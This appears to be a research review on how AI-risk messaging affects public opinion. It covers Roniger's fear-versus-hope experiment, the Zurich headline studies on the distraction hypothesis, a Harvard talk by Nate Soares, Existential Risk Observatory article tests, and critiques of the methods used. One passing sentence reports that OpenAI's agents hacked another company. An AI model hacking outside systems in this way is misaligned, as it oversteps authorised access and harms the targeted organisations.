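For her dissertation, Johanna Roniger, a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly allocated 1,200 Americans to four groups, or about 300 per group if the split was even. One group read a fearful article about AI catastrophe, one read a hopeful article, one read a mixed article, and the fourth was the control. Roniger avoided two weaknesses of AI Impacts' survey by including a control group and by asking about policy as well as risk.

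Afterwards, participants rated the levels of existential risk and large-scale risk from AI, each from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), and estimated how likely each was within five and ten years. Roniger then asked them whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs, whether they would support a six-month pause on some AI development, and whether they intended to read or talk more about the risks. To find out why the articles worked, she asked which emotions they had felt while reading, how credible they found the article and how effective they thought regulation would be.

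### What the three articles had in common

According to Roniger, all three articles gave the same basic warning that AI appears to be progressing fast and that later systems could be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misuse them or because humans lose control of them. The warning therefore expressed probability in words. Roniger varied the emotional appeal and did not set out to compare "will" with "could". The fear article dealt only with the risks, the hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

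Two articles can both use the word "could" and still leave readers with different estimates of the risk. Suppose Greta reads the fear article, Hugo reads the hope article, and both come to believe that AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody acts to prevent it. Hugo has also read about safety work and thinks it has a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe, so his estimate falls to 15%. Greta has read nothing about safety work, so hers stays at 30%. The difference comes from what Hugo learned, not from fear.

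The articles probably differed in how likely they made catastrophe seem as well as in tone, even though the warning they shared was hedged. A difference in readers' responses to the fear and hope articles could come from the emotions the articles aroused, the information about safety work or how likely catastrophe seemed. Roniger wrote all the articles herself to keep them fairly comparable, but acknowledged that they certainly differed in other ways too.

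### Fear raised perceived risk and cost some credibility

The fear article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. The differences between the groups were statistically significant on every measure of existential risk. In the control group, 2% of people called the risk extremely high, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. With 300 people in each group, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The fear article also cut the share who called the risk extremely low to a third of the control group's.

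This is a large effect for one article, and much stronger evidence than the average rise of 1.3 points that AI Impacts found. But only 9% of the people who had just read a frightening article chose the top of the scale.

However, people found the fear article less credible. Roniger concluded that fear raised perceived risk while lower credibility reduced it. The effect of fear was larger, so a fearful article better suits a campaigner who wants to raise perceived risk as much as possible with a single article.

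The result may not support using fear over a whole campaign. Roniger measured people's views just after they read one article, but a campaigner usually wants the same people to listen again next month. Some readers might remember the danger and forget their doubts about the article, while others might remember only that the source seemed alarmist.

The fear article's lower credibility is also not evidence against categorical claims. Readers may have distrusted the article because it was one-sided, because it was emotional, or because the catastrophe sounded far-fetched when nobody in the story was trying to prevent it. An article can have or avoid all these faults whether it says "will" or "could".

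### Support for a regulator and for a pause

All three articles raised support for an FDA-style regulator above the control group's level. Average support was highest after the hope article, but the differences among the three were not significant. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a pause. Support for a pause was more likely among people who felt more fear and less likely among those who felt more hope.

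Roniger based both questions on the Rethink Priorities poll of April 2023. Elsey and Moss (2023) report in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* that 70% of Americans favoured the regulator and 21% opposed it, while 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. If Roniger's control group held similar views, an article had more room to raise support for a pause than for a regulator.

The pause question briefly described both sides. To reduce demand effects, Elsey and Moss had added the view of technology leaders who opposed a pause and mentioned only that "some" leaders supported it. They found slightly less support than YouGov, whose three versions of the question got 58–61%. The added view may not explain that gap, since one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing view and still got 60%. The balanced question suited Roniger's experiment because it reminded people who had just read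 a one-sided article of the other side before they answered.

One possible reason fear increased support for a pause more than for a regulator is that companies could pause voluntarily, without government involvement. Elsey and Moss suggest this explanation for a different pattern, in which Democrats supported the regulator more than Republicans did but the parties did not differ on the pause. Someone who fears AI and distrusts federal agencies can consistently support a pause and oppose a regulator. The hope article may also have made a pause seem less necessary by describing other ways to reduce the risk.

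Readers of either the fearful or the hopeful article had significantly stronger intentions than the control group to look for more information and to start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. These effects were fairly small. Both fearful and hopeful feelings were associated with stronger intentions. Roniger did not report the same result for the mixed article, but that isn't good evidence that mixing the two tones backfires, because one article can narrowly pass a significance test and another fail it when their effects are almost the same.

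### How a mediation analysis works

Roniger's explanations rest on mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an article's effect into routes. Each route runs through something that changes in the reader, called a mediator, such as fear or credibility. In the simplest version,

effect through a mediator = (article's effect on the mediator) × (change in the outcome that goes with one more unit of the mediator)

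The second factor comes from comparing people within the same group. The total effect is the sum of the effects through each mediator plus a direct effect, which is the part the measured mediators don't explain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fear article raises fear by 2 points and lowers credibility by half a point, and that each point of fear or credibility goes with 0.4 points more perceived risk. The increase in fear then adds 0.8 points to perceived risk, and the loss of credibility subtracts 0.2. If the article has no direct effect, perceived risk rises by 0.6 points.

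*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an honours project led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about an AI risk such as deepfakes or chemical weapons. Some stories followed a single victim and others gave statistics. All of them raised concern, but the statistical ones left it 0.06 points lower than the stories about individuals. The analysis attributed 0.04 points of that gap to the statistical stories being less vivid and almost nothing to how controllable the risk seemed. The remaining direct effect of about 0.02 points was not significant.

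Ward's team concluded that vividness fully explained the gap. That conclusion is too strong, because the standard error of the direct effect was 0.03. The data are compatible with no direct effect or with one as large as the whole gap.

### Why feelings measured after reading do not prove the cause

Researchers can randomly assign which article people read, but not how frightened they feel. Frightened and calm readers of the same article differ in many other ways, and the effects of those differences can show up in a mediation analysis as effects of fear.

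As an extreme example, suppose half the people in each group are worriers and half are calm. Without an article, the worriers score 5 for both fear and perceived risk, and the calm people score 2 for both. The article's gloomy language raises everyone's fear by 1 point. Separately, its arguments raise everyone's perceived risk by 1 point.

| Group | Type of person | Fear | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
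| Control | Calm | 2 | 2 |
| Control | Worrier | 5 | 5 |
| Article | Calm | 3 | 3 |
| Article | Worrier | 6 | 6 |

Each extra point of fear goes with one extra point of perceived risk, so the analyst calculates an effect through fear of 1 × 1 = 1. This equals the total effect, so the analyst reports that fear explains all of it. But in this example fear had no effect on perceived risk. If the campaigner removed the gloomy language and kept the arguments, perceived risk would rise just as much.

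Causation can also run the other way, from opinion to mediator. Someone convinced by an argument that AI is dangerous may feel afraid as a result. Someone who already thought so may find the article credible because they agree with it, and someone who favours regulation for other reasons may say it would be effective. Asking about the mediator before the outcome doesn't solve this, because people can form the opinion before they answer either question.

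The random assignment still supports the finding that the fear article raised perceived risk more than the hope article did. It plausibly did so *because* it frightened people, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### Belief that regulation would work

Roniger's most useful suggestion for campaigners is that people need more than fear to support regulation. In her analysis, people who felt more fear tended to support a regulator more, but believing that regulation would work seemed to matter even more. She attributed the hope article's slightly higher average support at least partly to this belief and to the article's greater credibility, rather than to hopeful feelings themselves.

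This explains a difference between the articles that was not significant and may not exist. However, the two articles could have raised support by similar amounts in different ways, the fear article by frightening people and the hope article by convincing them that regulation works.

The idea also makes sense. Someone who thinks that AI will certainly kill everyone, whatever governments do, has no reason to support an agency that would fail. Roniger noted that Republicans perceived higher risk yet were less supportive of regulation, which would be odd if perceived risk were all that mattered. (The pattern may have changed since, because Democrats were the more worried party in the ABC News poll of October 2026.)

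Surveys offer mixed support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive of regulation, and interpreted this as a sign of some belief that governments are effective. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people's judgments of whether the European Union's rules were appropriate were among the strongest predictors of support for legal requirements. But people can think the present rules are too weak without believing that stronger ones would work.

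A larger, more recent survey conflicts with this finding. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it requires regulation, but trust in government made no significant difference. The two results are compatible if general trust in government is a poor measure of belief in a particular policy. A person can distrust the current government and still think an agency like the FDA would catch dangerous products.

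None of these surveys can show that changing the belief would change support. An experimenter could test that by giving everyone the same warning and giving a random half an extra paragraph on how regulators have made another dangerous technology safer. If support for a regulator were higher in that half than in the other, the paragraph would be the cause, whatever people said about their feelings.

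### What 300 people per group can detect

The lack of a significant difference among the articles on regulation does not mean that they worked equally well. When support is near 50%, the sample-size formula gives the smallest gap between two groups of 300 that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest reliable gap = √(7.84 × 0.5 / 300) ≈ 0.114

That is about 11 percentage points, or about 10 if support is near 70%, as in Elsey and Moss's poll. A 5-point difference would matter to a campaigner choosing between two drafts. But if the hope article really brought support to 75% and the fear article to 70%, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about 28% of the time. Roniger would have needed about 1,250 people per article to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

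Answers on a scale carry more information than a yes or no, but a study can still miss small differences. With two groups of 300, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is about 0.23 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on a seven-point scale if the standard deviation is 1.5.

The number of comparisons also creates a risk of false positives. There were ten outcomes (six measures of risk, two policies and two intentions), and the four groups can form six pairs, which makes 60 possible comparisons. If the articles had no effect, about 3 of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance, unless the analyst corrected for the number of tests. Chance is unlikely to explain the effect on perceived existential risk, which was large and appeared on every measure. The small effects on people's intentions are more doubtful.

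Roniger acknowledged these problems. It was her first study of this kind, she had one summer to write it, and she said she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses. She also said the statistical analyses were in "a bit of a mess" because she had trouble choosing them. She wanted other researchers to validate the findings, and thought it would help to ask a diverse sample the same questions before and after reading. She found it hard to give campaigners firm recommendations from this study alone, but advised them to decide whether they want to raise perceived risk as far as possible or only to a certain level.

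## Experiments with catastrophic news headlines and articles

People often come across warnings about AI as news headlines. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, report three randomized experiments that tested such headlines on 10,800 participants in total, nine times as many as in Roniger's experiment. They wanted to know whether warnings of extinction make people less concerned about the harm that AI already does. Like Roniger, they did not set out to compare "will" with "could".

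### The distraction hypothesis

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. Such complaints rest on what Hoes and Gilardi call the distraction hypothesis, the claim that a focus on extinction draws attention away from problems like biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Some critics add that this distraction suits technology companies.

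*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) formalizes one way the distraction could happen, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and these distract from real harms. It then questions each causal step. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction, and more investment would not necessarily make anyone neglect present harms.

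The simplest version of the hypothesis is that people who read about extinction become less concerned about present harms. An experiment on individual readers can test this, though it cannot test a claim about investment. If this version is true, campaigners who care about both kinds of risk would have a reason to tone down their extinction warnings.

### What participants read and rated

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a service that recruits people for studies, and nobody took part twice.

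In each experiment, one group saw five headlines about existential risks, each with a short lead text. A second group saw five about immediate risks, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and the control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style. Roniger wrote her own articles, which guarded less well against unintended differences in style.

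The main outcomes were three kinds of rating. For "capability", participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. This question mixes "will" and "could", so someone who thinks AI could kill everyone but won't has no clear way to answer. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question might also blend likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions on how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

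They also preregistered their 69 hypotheses across the three studies, putting them on record before collecting the data. Testing that many hypotheses makes some false positives likely, so the article gives a second set of P values adjusted for the number of tests.

### How far the headlines changed people's ratings

The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.

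| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
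| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.25, the same change as if one person in four had moved up a point and nobody else had moved. That is about 6% of the scale's length. On the ten-point scale, the rise was only about 3% of the length and was not significant after adjustment. The effect is therefore fairly small and depends somewhat on the answer format.

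All three estimates are for capability. The article's text gives no such estimate for the likelihood of a catastrophe within ten years, which is closer to P(doom). The article is therefore good evidence for campaigners that catastrophic headlines make AI seem more dangerous, but weaker evidence that they make people expect a catastrophe.

Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts negative ones. In Study 1, reading about catastrophe also made AI seem more capable of causing present harms, and this effect was almost two-thirds as large as the effect on its perceived capability to cause catastrophe. Perhaps the headlines made AI seem more powerful in general.

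The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2. It narrowly misses significance after adjustment and did not recur in Study 3, which was larger. But if both studies measured the same effect, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so something else may have differed. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated just one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points.

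Even a real fall in ratings might not mean that people cared less. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may save the 9s and 10s for that and give job losses a 7, even though they are as worried about job losses as before.

Because the samples were large, the P values imply that the Study 3 estimates are compatible with falls of at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales. This is good evidence against a large distraction in individual readers. The title's "do not distract" is a bit too strong for the impact ratings. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

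*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong essay, accepts the finding and argues that any bias would have worked against it, because Hoes dismissively mentioned "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. This is a fair reply to anyone who suspects her of favouring extinction warnings.

### Whether present harms stayed the greater worry

In Study 3, participants rated existential risks well below immediate risks on both capability and likelihood, and the order stayed the same among people who had just read five catastrophic headlines. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones.

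The conclusion goes slightly beyond the questions, which were about what AI can do and what will probably happen. Misinformation from AI already exists, so people should rate it as more likely within ten years than a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe worries them more. The ten-year limit also lowers the rating for extinction, as Rethink Priorities found when it compared ten years with fifty.

The impact ratings are harder to interpret. Participants gave existential and immediate risks similar scores for how significant they would be if they happened. Taken literally, this means they considered a catastrophe for humanity about as significant as job losses. Many people presumably gave a high score to anything that sounded bad, which would have left little room on the scale to show how much worse one outcome was than another.

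For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 and asked them to rate their concern about eight possible results of AI from 1 to 7. Almost 40% were "extremely concerned" about fake photos and audio that could sway an election, and another 18% were "very concerned". Just over half were very or extremely concerned about scams by AI-generated calls and messages, compared with 32% for medical care from a robot. These are high levels of worry about near-term harms, but the survey did not ask about extinction (the closest item was robots becoming conscious), so its results don't show which worry is greater.

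### No comparison of "will" and "could"

Newspaper headlines about catastrophe can use "will" or "could", or they can report that experts gave a warning, as in "Experts warn that AI could wipe out humanity". This third type can be true even if the experts are wrong, and it relies on their authority without specifying how large the risk is.

Hoes and Gilardi print their headlines in an appendix, but they treat the five that each person saw as a single message and report no comparison between them. They describe the existential narrative in hedged terms, saying that AI systems "could elude human control". The results are therefore about catastrophe as a topic, and a campaigner can't use them to choose between a certain and a hedged version of the same headline.

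The data are public, so someone else could test whether reading more categorical headlines led to higher ratings. This would be impossible if everyone in the group read the same five headlines, because they all saw the same mix of categorical and hedged ones. If a computer drew the five at random from a longer list, some people would by chance have seen more categorical headlines than others, and an analyst could compare their ratings. But real headlines that differ in certainty usually differ in subject too, as AI Impacts' arguments did, so the subject could explain a difference in ratings.

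The sample might also be too small. Suppose the existential group in Study 3 had 1,200 people, a quarter of the total, and half of them saw mostly categorical headlines. If ratings on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, then

smallest reliable gap = 2.8 × 1.2 × √(2 / 600) ≈ 0.19 points

Reading five catastrophic headlines, compared with reading nothing, had an effect of 0.25 points. A test of this size could reliably detect a difference in effect between "will" and "could" only if that difference were almost as large.

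### Hopeful and ominous texts about AI

A campaigner may care more about support for AI development than about ratings of risk, and the two aren't always closely related. In the survey by Palm and colleagues, each extra point of agreement that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI was associated with 0.22 points more concern, but only 0.07 points less support for developing AI. These are correlations, and the researchers called for work on how communication changes support.

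*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, published in *Science Communication* in 2021, describes an experiment within a nationally representative online survey. Some participants read a text that framed AI as social progress, and others read one that framed it as a Pandora's box. Participants then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI. Those who read the progress text were more supportive of AI than those who read the Pandora's box text.

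Framing can therefore affect views on policy as well as risk. The gap between the two groups does not by itself show whether the ominous text reduced support or the hopeful text increased it.

The experiment also varied the pictures participants saw. Some showed virtual assistants, personal robots, or menacing AIs from films, and some participants saw no picture. The images made no difference to participants' opinions, which offers some reassurance to campaigners who worry that a newspaper will illustrate their warning with a menacing robot.

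The study has the same limits as the Zurich experiments as a test of certainty. A Pandora's box is a metaphor that gives no probability. It resembles a conditional claim, since the evils escape if someone opens the box, but the progress text was about a different subject, so the result cannot show what a more or less certain warning would have done.

### What a few headlines can show

Participants in an online study read what they are given, but a person scrolling through the news may not notice a headline. If only one in ten people notices it, an effect of 0.25 points among readers becomes an average of 0.025 points among everyone who could have seen it. A categorical headline might attract more readers than a hedged one, and an experiment that guarantees attention would miss this, one of its main advantages. The experiment would also miss any extra ridicule the categorical headline might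 attract.

The researchers measured responses right after people read the headlines, so the effects may fade. Demand effects could also inflate the rise in catastrophic ratings. They are less of a problem for the distraction result, since few people would guess that the researchers were looking for a change in views on bias.

By 2024, many participants, including those in the control group, would already have heard warnings of extinction, such as coverage of the CAIS statement. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five more headlines beyond the news participants had already seen. If a year of such coverage had already distracted the public from present harms, it would have distracted the control group too, and comparing the groups would not reveal that effect. The fieldwork also took place two years before OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and a headline about AI escaping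 control may sound less speculative now.

Rating scales also don't require people to prioritize. Ines can give both extinction and biased software an 8, but if she has one evening a month for politics, she has to choose between them. Institutions face the same problem. A parliamentary committee that spends its only AI hearing on extinction has neglected bias, even if its members are concerned about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like portrayals of AI, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. According to the review, the Zurich finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

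Hoes and Gilardi collected some evidence closer to such choices. In Study 1, people ranked risks by impact, said how important other social problems were, and decided whether to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Study 2 also measured support for AI policies. The article focuses on capability, likelihood and impact, but an analyst could use the public data to check whether catastrophic headlines led to more signatures than headlines about present harms. There is some reason to doubt that they did, since Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that existential risk was the weakest theme in a test of messages meant to mobilize the public.

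## Audiences measured before and after a warning

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University spent an hour at a talk by Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many of them answered the same questions before and after the event. The warning they heard was much longer than the five headlines each participant read in the Zurich experiments.

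The book's argument is nearly categorical. Its central sentence, quoted in the online review *Book Review*, is that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Soares, who helped to evaluate his own talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to warn about superhuman AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they are trained on human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

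The main question was how likely it is that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares adapted it from AI Impacts' expert survey by telling people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Someone who is calm only because they expect governments to step in would therefore give a high figure. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". They also rated their confidence in their answer from 1 to 5 and said how far they agreed with the CAIS statement.

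The results cover the 89 people who answered both times.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median range for the probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the probability at 40% or more | 57% | 65% |
| Mean confidence (1–5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Very or completely confident | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed with the CAIS statement | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed with it | 73% | 85% |

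Kestin and Soares report in their abstract that the median rose from 50% to 70% after the event. This overstates the shift, because they treat each range as its midpoint and the median can only jump from one midpoint to the next. The mean rose by about 6 points. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. Chance is unlikely to explain a split that uneven, which would occur less than once in 8,000 tries if each person who moved had been equally likely to go either way.

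The audience heard a nearly certain warning that everyone will die if AI development continues on its present course. Afterward, about a third of them still put the risk below 40%, and most were not nearly certain it would happen.

The people who knew least about the subject moved most.

| Had heard about the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
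| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Only two "experts" moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, but it is simpler to suppose that the experts already knew Soares's case and learned little from it.

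The order of the questions may also explain part of the pattern. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people shaken by the talk might have decided that they had known very little beforehand.

AI Impacts found that P(doom) mostly fell among people who read an argument followed by objections. The Harvard audience also heard objections, but their estimates rose. Soares was there to answer the objections, which fits a suggestion from one of AI Impacts' readers that campaigners should follow each counterargument with a response. However, the two audiences had little in common, and the formats were very different, since the Harvard audience spent an hour with Soares and AI Impacts' participants read a paragraph on a screen.

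### Why the book's authors speak bluntly

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that people who fear extinction do harm by talking about something milder. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares thinks listeners notice the mismatch between a fear that everyone will die and a request for paperwork, and find it "fishy". He also thinks the mild version drew attention to the wrong issue. Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance described regulation as a burden on a promising industry, which Soares took as a sign that they had never heard the bill's real purpose.

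He adds that people notice shame, so a speaker who treats the danger as an embarrassing fringe belief teaches listeners to do the same.

Soares's argument is mostly about which danger to name, and only partly about certainty. He counts it as cowardice to talk about terrorists with bioweapons when one's real worry is superintelligence, and as courage to call the race to superintelligence "ridiculously risky", which is a probabilistic claim. He accepts that a speaker can tell a senator "you don't have to agree with me", and that overconfidence can cause a backlash. Someone who puts the risk at 25% could follow nearly all of his advice by saying so plainly.

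He does object to one kind of hedging. He suspects that when an official asks how bad things look, some advocates get stuck on whether the risk is 25% or 90% and communicate only "wishy-washy uncertainty". He thinks they should start with what they are sure of, which is that companies are building superintelligence without knowing what they are doing. One commenter replied that he knew of nobody who spoke to officials without confidence for that reason.

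Soares's evidence comes from endorsements and meetings. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for comments on the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also describes a dinner where the other guests raised modest concerns, such as AI helping Iran with nuclear material. An elected official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out.

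These testimonials were selected in several ways, most of which Soares describes himself. Famous strangers rarely answered his emails, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. No member of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public. Nobody showed the same officials a hedged version of the book for comparison. The official at the dinner held his view before anyone spoke bluntly to him, so the story shows that such people exist but not how to create more of them.

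Even someone who endorses a book may add a hedge that its title leaves out. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, former White House official Jon Wolfsthal calls the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" lead to human annihilation.

A commenter named Buck agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, but thought they shouldn't act as if a belief were obvious when the listener doesn't share it, because the listener may wonder whether the speaker takes them for an idiot. After SB 1047 failed, a friend of Soares who had helped draft it thought a milder bill might have passed, while Soares thought the bill's mildness was the problem. Soares admits that the episode fits both views.

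Yudkowsky has another reason for bluntness, which no message test could refute. When Albergotti (2025) asked him about sounding alarmist, in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, he conceded that some people might be turned off but said that at some point someone "just has to say what's actually happening". A person who believes the categorical claim may feel bound to make it even if a hedged one would persuade more people.

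### Articles and videos from 2022 and 2023

An earlier set of before-and-after studies included one of Yudkowsky's own articles. The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory ran the first study in December 2022 and describes it in its *Paper Summary*. It recruited 500 American and Dutch people through Prolific, split them into ten groups of 50, and showed each group one article or video. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

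The group also asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction. It counted someone as more aware if AI appeared on their list for the first time or moved up. By that measure, 26% to 64% of viewers became more aware, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. But the group counted a fall as "no effect", so random changes of mind can only add to the total. If AI Impacts had scored its survey the same way, it would have reported that 20% of people became more worried and left out the 15% who became less so. The average probability is more trustworthy because rises and falls can cancel out.

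A CNN clip about a warning from Stephen Hawking did especially well, with the hedged headline "A.I. could be end of human race". One reader of the summary credited Hawking's reputation, while another thought the clip did well because its interviewee, James Barrat, was a very good speaker.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again 50 for each item, and added a rating of concern from 0 to 10.

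| Item | Message of the headline | More aware | Rise in mean probability (points) | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | How to stop AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell | AI experiments must be paused | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus | AI needs a six-month pause | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, Yudkowsky | The only answer is to shut AI down | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
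| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy | Uncontrollable AI looks more likely than ever | 30–48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | AI wiping out humanity is "not inconceivable" | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video | The White House responds to concerns | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

Yudkowsky's article, which also circulated as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, was probably the most certain of the seven. It describes AI as a technology that "will kill everyone". It produced the largest rise in probability, while the Fox News article, which had the most cautious headline, produced one of the smallest. These results fit the idea that certainty works, but they don't prove it.

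The other *Time* article is a useful comparison because it appeared in the same magazine and its headline refers only to likelihood. It raised the average probability by 7 points less than Yudkowsky's did, but the two articles raised concern by the same amount. They also differed in their authors and demands.

Groups of 50 are also too small for this comparison. Suppose all seven items were equally good, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points. The expected gap between the best and worst of seven groups would be

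2.70 × 20 / √50 ≈ 7.6 points

where 2.70 is the average gap, in standard deviations, between the highest and lowest of seven random draws. The actual gap was about 7 points, so chance alone could have produced the whole ranking.

The Existential Risk Observatory attributed the ranking to trust in the outlets. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with an average of about 58% for Fox News. Trust may well matter, but it cannot explain the gap between two articles in *Time*.

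These audiences were also much newer to the subject than people are now. Before the warning, only 7% of participants in the first study and 12% in the second named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the figure for Americans reached 34% in 2026. If newcomers change their views most, as they did at Harvard, the same articles might have less effect today.

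### Asking people whether they have changed their minds

Noah Wilson reported a much larger effect in a pilot with 100 Americans. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about as many said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Twenty participants were his friends and family, and the rest came from Prolific.

Wilson randomly assigned each person one of four texts: a summary of expert opinion, an explanation of how AI pursues goals too literally, an analogy in which an eight-year-old must hire someone to run a company, and a story about gradually losing control to AI. All four hedged the danger or attached a condition to it. The story scored highest and the explanation lowest, but the differences were not significant. The summary of expert opinion, which included the 5% figure, had come last in AI Impacts' survey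 but did not in Wilson's test.

Wilson asked people about their concern only after they had read the texts, when he asked how the reading had affected them. Measuring concern both before and after can give very different results. Suppose Jonas has worried about AI for years and reads a warning that tells him nothing new. Asked whether he is now more or less concerned, he picks "more concerned" because "no change" sounds to him like indifference. If Wilson had asked him to rate his concern before and after reading, Jonas would have given the same number twice.

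When people are asked whether something changed their opinion, they may answer by stating the opinion itself. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, call this "response substitution." They describe a 2017 poll in which 29% of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Most of those voters presumably meant that they supported him anyway.

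Graham and Coppock compared the results of randomized experiments with answers to questions that ask people directly how the same information changed their opinion. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* reports that these questions gave the wrong direction of effect in 12 of 20 cases. A different format, which asks people for their opinion and then for what it would have been without the information, gave the wrong direction in 3. In *How to Ask About Attitude Change*, SurveyMonkey tried both formats on concern about COVID after a new variant appeared. When asked directly about change, 39% of people said they were more concerned, compared with 17% in the other format.

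Some of Wilson's readers surely became more worried, but 79% is a poor estimate of how many. He also cited an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's f) as confirmation that the texts shifted concern. That statistic measures how far the four texts differed from one another, so it would be zero if all four had frightened readers equally.

### What can go wrong without a control group

Kestin and Soares avoided Wilson's problem by asking the same questions twice, about an hour apart. But they had no control group, so something other than the talk's arguments could have caused the shift in answers.

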